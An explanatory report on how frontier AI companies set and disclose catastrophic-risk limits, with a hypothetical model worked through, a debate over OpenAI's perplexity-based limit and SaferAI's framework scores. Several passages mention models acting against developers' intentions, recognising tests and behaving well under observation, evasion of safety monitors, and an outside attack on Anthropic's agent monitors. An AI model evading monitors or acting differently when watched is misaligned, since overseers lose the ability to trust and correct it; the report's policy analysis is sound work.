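# Independent assessments of how frontier AI companies manage catastrophic risk

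## How frontier AI companies say they manage catastrophic risk

Frontier AI companies, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, which is a policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risk from their models. When they release a major new model, they usually also publish a model report that describes the tests they ran and the results. Because the companies write both documents themselves, outside groups have scored the frameworks, graded the companies, audited the reports and run their own tests.

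A working definition of "frontier" AI, from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, is general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The models that qualify change as the technology advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have long since overtaken all three.

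Frameworks cover a narrow class of harm and mostly leave everyday product problems to other policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey by the industry's own association, describes an emerging consensus on what belongs in them. Companies worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, or could find and exploit software flaws well enough to cripple critical infrastructure. They also worry about loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Many frameworks also cover automated AI research, since models that speed up the building of better models could make AI advance too fast for all the other precautions to keep up.

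There is no shared numerical threshold for "catastrophic" harm. The Forum describes it as severe harm to many people or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, sets a lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### Why the frameworks appeared in 2023

Companies could not foresee what a new model would be able to do. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive said that more computing power improves models in a fairly predictable way overall, but nobody can say when a model will gain a particular skill, and some of those skills are dangerous (Amodei, 2023). He asked the audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have rocket boosters. Companies can still write rules that require them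 to test often and, if a dangerous ability turns up, to hold back until protections are ready.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023, and credited the approach to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR. The British government was calling for much the same thing under the name "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic welcomed the call in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. A week after Anthropic's policy came out, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed what any such policy should settle: which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the company needs, how it will test, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

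Part of the appeal was political, because people who thought AI extremely dangerous and people who thought the alarm premature could both accept a rule that applies only if the dangerous abilities appear. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and said they were no substitute for regulation. It also proposed letting a company continue past its own limits if it judged its competitors' progress too dangerous to leave unanswered and had tried every other remedy, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

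Several current frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, a looser version of that exception, which lets a company judge its risk or relax its safeguards based on what competitors have released. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this is dangerous because if every company adds only a little risk to what is already on the market, the total can still rise substantially without any single release exceeding a limit.

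### What companies promised at Seoul

OpenAI followed Anthropic by publishing a Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on May 21, 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and each committed to publishing a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

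In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies' central promise is to state the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They also agree to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close their models are to reaching them. They will continue developing or deploying a model only if they judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

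The commitments are strongly worded, but they are voluntary and leave companies a good deal of discretion. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place, by the deployment setting or by "other relevant risk factors", so it can comply without stating a probability of harm. The one firm constraint is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

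### What the frameworks have in common

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without the company's restrictions. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify when or how often the company will test its models. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven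 include a commitment to draw out a model's full ability in testing.

METR checked only whether each policy contains an element, which is a low bar. It counts OpenAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI pledges not to deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, but its chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The comparison also dates quickly. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a different structure, with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and an appendix on competitors.

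### One model, step by step

Most frameworks share an "if-then" logic. For example, a company building a hypothetical model called Larch is worried about biological weapons. It sets a capability threshold in advance, which Larch crosses if it could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and release a known biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used thresholds close to this one.

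The company must now find out whether Larch can do that. The direct experiment, which nobody can run, would give the model to one group of determined amateurs, withhold it from another, and see who produced a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the substitutes, which get cheaper as they less closely resemble that experiment. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. Researchers can watch amateurs work with a human expert on call, then ask the model the questions the amateurs asked the expert. Written questions about biology are the cheapest and most common test. Answering them is easier than guiding someone through a weapons project, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score does little to show whether the model could provide that guidance.

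A model's poor score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, involves giving the model tools, better prompts and more computing time, or testing a version that does not refuse requests.

Suppose Larch matches specialist virologists on questions about failed laboratory procedures. The company has no proof that Larch could guide an amateur to a weapon, but it can no longer rule that out, so it acts as though Larch has crossed the capability threshold. It trains the model to refuse weapons questions, adds a second model to screen conversations, and tightens security around the weights. To meet the company's safeguard threshold, Larch must give hired attackers usable answers to fewer than 1 in 100 weapons questions over 500 hours of attempts. In the first test, the attackers get usable answers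 to 6 in 100. The company delays the release, retrains the screening model and repeats the test. The rate falls to 1 in 200, so the company puts Larch on sale and has staff watch for new ways around the protections.

If the second round had also failed, the company would have continued the hold. A framework like that of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, would have required the company to stop making the model more capable if it could not secure the weights.

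### Four kinds of limit

Larch's developer measured an ability and then a set of protections, but did not estimate how likely the model is to contribute to an attack. Connecting those measurements to risk would require two further limits. The table gives invented figures for both measurements and both limits.

| Term | What it limits | An example for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The most risk the company says it will accept | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that Larch contributes to an attack that kills over 1,000 people |
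| Risk threshold | The level of estimated risk above which the company must act or stop | An estimate above 1 in 50,000 per year triggers extra safeguards |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do before stronger safeguards apply | Significant help to a science graduate in making a known biological weapon |
| Safeguard threshold | How well protections must work once the model crosses the capability threshold | Attackers get usable answers to fewer than 1 in 100 questions in 500 hours |

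*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a company has set its risk tolerance and capability threshold, the minimum strength of its safeguards follows. Without a risk tolerance, there is no way to tell whether a safeguard requirement such as "fewer than 1 in 100" is far stricter than necessary or much too weak.

Companies have a reason for preferring capability thresholds, since estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues accept this but recommend that companies set risk thresholds anyway, use them to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. When they wrote in 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

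Inconsistent vocabulary makes it harder to see what kind of threshold a company has set. Koessler and colleagues treat "risk tolerance" and "risk threshold" as synonyms, though a company may well want a threshold that triggers action before risk reaches the maximum it will tolerate. Meta uses "risk threshold" for levels defined by how much a model helps with a threat scenario, so the phrase's appearance in a framework doesn't mean that anyone has estimated a risk. xAI gives one of the few numbers, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions. That figure measures how reliably the model refuses, regardless of what it knows, so it is a safeguard threshold. Other companies usually define the last check before release without a number. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it.

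### Model reports

A framework sets rules for all of a company's models, and a model report (companies usually call it a system card or model card) describes how the company applied them to one model. Larch's report would describe the virology questions, the specialists' scores, the attackers' two rounds and the decision to release. In a real case, Google disclosed in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report that the model had improved enough at cyberattack tasks to pass an "early warning alert threshold", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Readers can learn from the report that the alert went off, but they need the framework to find out what Google must then do. The company still chooses which tests to run and how much of them to describe.

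### The kinds of evidence

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is limited evidence on how well these risk management practices work in the real world. The existing evidence comes from several different kinds of work.

Theoretical work, such as that of Campos and colleagues, draws on aviation and nuclear power to define what a complete risk management policy would contain, without judging any particular company. Other researchers score companies' published frameworks against such a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives twelve frameworks a median score of 18% and cautions that written commitments may not match practice. Expert panels grade companies on a wider range of behavior, using evidence sheets such as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).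 Their grades depend on personal judgment and largely on what companies disclose. Auditors of model reports check whether the published results support the company's conclusion that a model is safe, but an auditor who has only the report cannot see tests the company left out.

Other assessments test the models themselves. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure performance on set tasks but do not show whether the skill would carry over to a real attack. Uplift trials come closer to showing this because they compare people who have AI help with people who do not, but they are slow and expensive and must use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

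Outsiders with access can examine what a company does not publish. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading Anthropic's framework would not have revealed them, but a review like this covers only the systems the company opens up. Finally, assessors can look at what companies did when a deadline arrived or a model crossed a threshold. This is the most direct evidence of whether a company follows its own framework, but it covers only the promises that have been tested so far.

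## What a defined limit on acceptable risk would contain

A complete risk tolerance names a harm of a given severity, a probability, and the period over which that probability applies. Larch's hypothetical tolerance, for example, is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills over 1,000 people. The period matters because applying the same 1 in 10,000 to five years on the market would make the yearly limit five times stricter.

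Safety engineers already define risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. It prefers Guide 51 to the general business standard, ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives and so covers opportunities as well as harms. The paper also puts the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone has identified or estimated a particular danger. Otherwise, a company could wait for the estimate and then pick a limit that its model already meets.

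Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) give developers similar advice in a University of California, Berkeley paper, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They list setting risk-tolerance thresholds among the minimum steps they expect of a developer, and want developers to check the thresholds at every major decision to proceed. They quote the US standards agency NIST, which recommends halting development and deployment when "catastrophic risks are present" until the developer can manage them. But some small chance of catastrophe is always present, so the rule is hard to apply until someone specifies how large a chance counts.

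### How other industries state theirs

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, proposed a limit in 2001 that meets every part of the definition. Under the proposal, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site would be intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance calls for any failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely to have a probability on the order of one in a billion per hour. The European regulator's guidance on the equivalent rule explains the arithmetic. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed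 one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a figure the guidance describes as arbitrary. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives one in a billion per hour for each.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a typical neighbor's existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the accident goal comes to roughly 1 in 2 million per year. Inspectors cannot check a plant against that number directly, so the commission's staff use a substitute that engineers can calculate: serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

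Regulators in both industries started with a level of harm to the public and used it to derive a figure for a single machine or part. AI companies have mostly started instead by describing what a worrying model could do.

Risk also adds up across reactors or companies that each stay within a limit. A hundred reactors that each just met the core-damage limit would produce about one damaged core per century. If ten AI companies each adopted Larch's tolerance and used all of it, the public would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills over 1,000 people.

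### Turning a tolerance into thresholds

An AI company can measure test scores and how often its safeguards fail. A risk model connects these measurements to the company's yearly probability of contributing to a massacre, which the company cannot measure. It sets out the steps between an AI model's release and the harm, and puts a number on each.

Campos and colleagues call the capability threshold a "key risk indicator" and the safeguard threshold a "key control indicator". The company sets the two thresholds so that a model that only just meets both leaves residual risk within the tolerance.

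Koessler and colleagues suggest wording a limit as a maximum increase in risk. In their example, a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. This wording separates the model's contribution from the risk that existed before it.

The same approach works for Larch. Every number below is invented.

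- Ten groups a year try to make and release a known biological weapon, and all of them would use Larch if they could.
- Without AI, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people.
- Unrestricted help from Larch multiplies that chance by 5.
- Larch's safeguards block 98% of the groups, which then have the same chance as they would without AI.

The risk that Larch adds is:

**attempts per year × chance of success without AI × (multiplier − 1) × share of misuse that gets through**

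Subtracting 1 from the multiplier removes the risk that would exist anyway. The result is 10 × 0.0001 × 4 × 0.02, or 0.00008, which is 1 in 12,500 per year. That is just within the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 but above Larch's risk threshold of 1 in 50,000, so the company has to add safeguards.

The company can also work backwards to find its other thresholds. Without safeguards, Larch would use up the whole tolerance if it improved an attacker's chances by only 10%, so the capability threshold belongs at that level. At a multiplier of 5, the safeguards must block at least 97.5% of misuse to stay within the tolerance, and at least 99.5% to reach the risk threshold.

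These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Change to the example | Added risk per year | Compared with the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 12,500 | Just within it |
| Chance of success without AI is 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 125,000 | Well within it |
| Chance of success without AI is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 8 times too high |
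| Safeguards miss 20% of misuse | 1 in 1,250 | 8 times too high |
| Larch multiplies the chance of success by 50 | About 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 10 times too high |

If the company's experts consider the three figures for success without AI equally likely, the average added risk is about 1 in 3,400 per year. That is roughly three times the tolerance, even though the middle estimate is within it. A company that reports only its best guess can therefore understate its risk considerably, even if none of its individual estimates is wrong.

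The share of misuse that gets through is also hard to estimate from a test. In Larch's second round of testing, hired attackers got usable answers to 1 in 200 weapons questions. The share of attackers who get help could be much higher, because someone who asked 300 questions, each with an independent 1 in 200 chance of a usable answer, would have a 78% chance of getting at least one. A single answer is far from enough to build a weapon, so the company also needs to know how many answers a group needs before its chances of building one improve.

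Even then, the model is incomplete. Easy access to Larch might tempt more groups to try. Someone might also publish a way around the safeguards, and then the share that gets through would jump for every group at once. A fuller risk model would include both possibilities, but its inputs would be more uncertain.

### The argument over numbers

Supporters of numerical limits want outsiders to be able to disagree with a company in detail. When a company publishes a tolerance and a calculation, a biologist can dispute the multiplier and a security researcher can dispute the share of misuse blocked. Critics can do little more than contradict a company that says only that its safeguards are adequate. A common unit also helps the company decide whether its next million dollars would do more good in screening conversations or in protecting the model's weights.

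A numerical limit also separates the factual question of how likely an attack is from the moral question of how much risk of an attack the public should bear. The people who would bear that risk have a strong claim to answer the moral question. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set such limits, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

Nobody has a base rate for catastrophes caused with the help of AI, because the AI industry has no record comparable to the millions of flight hours that airlines could count. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report on risk taxonomies and thresholds describes a practice that starts instead from threat scenarios and the capabilities they would require.

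Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, did this by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. AI companies can break an attack into steps in the same way, but their estimates would probably be less reliable. Engineers can test a pump thousands of times, and unlike an attacker, it will not change its behavior to get around a safeguard.

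The Rasmussen study also shows the danger of false precision. In 1978 an expert review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating its overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had already identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. Its analysis of the sources of risk was more useful than its overall estimate, which suggests that AI companies should publish ranges and look closely at which inputs matter most.

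Companies also have a reason to keep their risk estimates low. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, Richard Feynman, a member of the commission investigating the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An AI company that wants to release a model is under similar pressure. Capability thresholds do not remove this pressure, because a company can also test a model halfheartedly and report that it fell short of the threshold. Independent estimates and published inputs would help in both cases.

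Disagreement about the risk model is harder to answer. As the Larch example shows, two careful experts who differ tenfold on one input can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The problem is worse for loss of control, where there is no count of attempts or baseline success rate without AI to multiply. As a partial remedy, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Berkeley researchers (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues add that developers should track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them.

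As Koessler and colleagues accept, this uncertainty is a good reason not to let a single estimate decide whether a model goes on sale. It does not justify leaving the tolerance unstated, because a company can say how much risk it would accept without estimating how much risk a model poses.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" based on measures such as perplexity. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

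Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers then test the model on text it has not seen and average the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and lower values mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

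Pachocki linked values on this scale to abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*: GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation; GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps; and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

The proposal lacks every part of the definition of acceptable risk, since it gives no severity of harm, probability or period. Its perplexity limit is a capability threshold, and its monitoring milestone is a safeguard threshold. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes'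 *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

No risk model connects perplexity to harm, either. Pachocki said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity values, and that OpenAI does not know what will appear next. Knowing that Larch scored 0.70 would not help anyone estimate how much it improves an attacker's chances.

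The scale is a poor guide even to how far a model exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI passed humans years ago, long before anyone would have called it superintelligent.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

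Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's own graph also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

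A cap on loss could make models more dangerous. Kaplan expects that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have also done better on its automated tests for misaligned behavior. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize tests, so the lower scores may partly reflect good behavior under observation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. Even so, a measure of risk should at least rise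 when danger rises, and it is unclear whether loss does.

Other critics doubt that companies could enforce the limit fairly. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Deliberate gaming may be a bigger problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

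Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures. The monitor tests come closest to supplying part of a risk model, because evading oversight is a plausible step toward loss of control. But a company could adopt all of these measures without stating what chance of losing control it would accept.

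Larsen and colleagues support OpenAI's limit despite its flaws. They think current methods for aligning, controlling and securing AI are so inadequate that slowing down is clearly right, whatever the exact probability of disaster. If they are correct, even a crude limit is useful without a stated risk tolerance. Deciding when to raise the limit is harder. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause, and that progress could be very fast once the limit rose. The decision requires judging how much risk would remain and whether that amount is acceptable, but neither OpenAI's proposal nor Kaplan's alternative gives a figure for acceptable risk.

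## Scores of the published policies against risk-management standards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, has scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that none states a complete risk tolerance. Most companies describe the harm they want to prevent, and a few put a figure on its size, but no company says how high a probability of that harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conducted the study, using the standard of Campos and colleagues.

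### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The study covers the same twelve companies as METR's comparison, all of which published a framework after promising to do so at Seoul. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. SaferAI went beyond checking that each element was present and asked how fully each company had worked it out, using 65 criteria in four groups:

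- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones and traces how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** its risk tolerance, its capability and safeguard thresholds, and what it will do if it cannot meet them.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards, the evidence that they work, and its plans for monitoring them.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process and what the public learns.

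Each criterion has a checklist and a mark from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") earn more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria carry different weights within a group, but each group counts for a quarter of the overall score.

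One researcher marked the first three groups and another marked governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for consistency between companies. The team read over 100 pages of policy and published more than 100,000 words explaining its marks.

The scores below come from the study's 2026 revision, in which Anthropic scores 34%, Meta 21% and xAI 16%. In July 2025, SaferAI had given them 35%, 22% and 18%. The revision covers the frameworks that xAI and Google DeepMind updated in the second half of 2025. For Anthropic, it uses version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

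### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
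| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic's overall score is the average of its four group scores: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34% after rounding. No company reaches 50% in any group.

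The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring provision on every criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another's provisions. Some of the best provisions come from companies outside the five leading developers. Amazon gets the top score for security measures, 74%, with a description that runs to nearly three pages and includes the encryption standards. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gets 90% for the timing of its tests, which it promises to run every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

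Even the imaginary company would score poorly on some criteria. All twelve companies score 10% or less on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and all score 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The median score for measures against loss of control is 6%. Anthropic, for example, promised to develop an affirmative argument that a highly capable model is safe, but gave no plan for doing so.

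Cohere ranks last partly because its policy has a different aim. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere also rejects some catastrophic scenarios outright, including self-replicating AI, because it considers the research on their likelihood immature, and it receives little credit for this under SaferAI's standard.

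### How companies describe acceptable risk

Every company scores below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scores highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. SaferAI grades companies on whether they describe the unacceptable harm, give a probability for it, and explain how they set the limit. Most get some credit for the description but almost none for the other two parts. Meta gets 75% for its description, but judging by the published scores, that part counts for only about a quarter of the tolerance score.

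Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarizes the versions in force in early June 2026. The table combines these summaries with passages that Stelling and colleagues quote.

| Company | Severity of the harm | Likelihood of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
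| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A meaningful increase in risk |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | A "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk |
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | The model could substantially contribute |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition | A "heightened risk" |

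xAI and OpenAI set very different thresholds for severity. An attack that killed 500 people, injured few others and did $20 billion in damage would be well over xAI's threshold but would not count as severe harm for OpenAI. Nobody can tell which policy is more permissive without the missing probabilities, because a company could accept a high chance of a small disaster or only a tiny chance of a large one.

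**OpenAI** specifies how large a harm counts as severe, but not how likely that harm may be. A model reaches its "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and its "Critical" threshold if it could open up new ones. OpenAI could add a probability limit of 1 in 100 per year, or 1 in 1,000,000, to its definition of severe harm without changing the rest of the framework. SaferAI gives OpenAI 10% on this criterion, solely for specifying the size of the harm.

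**xAI** comes closest to mentioning a probability, since a "non-trivial" risk must be above some minimum, but it does not specify that minimum. Its definition also covers only deliberate misuse, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so it excludes a model that causes the same number of deaths after escaping its developers' control.

**Meta** lists the outcomes that it "must strive to prevent". If Meta means this literally, it tolerates zero risk, and no one could prove that a useful model meets that limit. If it means something weaker, the reader has to guess how much weaker. Meta's newest framework lists three outcomes for cyberattacks, three for chemical and biological weapons and two for loss of control. The scenarios are easy to picture, but "widespread" economic damage could mean millions of dollars or billions.

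**Google DeepMind** is the vaguest of the five. SaferAI gives it 10% for its description because it defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". In version 3.0 of its framework, the company writes of its thresholds for models that might act against their developers' intentions that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, but the boundary between the two tiers is still unclear.

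**Anthropic** now defines catastrophe differently in two documents. The figures in the table come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses the severity threshold in California's law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme cases, such as threats to human survival. According to the Future of Life Institute, whether a risk is acceptable under the compliance framework depends on both the scale and the probability of harm. Those are the right factors, but Anthropic sets no figure for the probability.

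Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also recommends an industry-wide standard under which developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing their models. This resembles the limit Koessler and colleagues suggest, a maximum increase in the likelihood of a particular harm. Anthropic's standard would be a usable tolerance if the company replaced "significantly" with a number.

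None of the twelve companies documents how it chose its limits. Google DeepMind scores 10% for mentioning research and information from industry forums, and nearly all the others score zero on seeking outside advice. Readers therefore cannot tell why OpenAI set its limit at thousands of victims or why xAI set its limit at a hundred.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justifying them, and leaving a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail.

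### Where the frameworks do contain numbers

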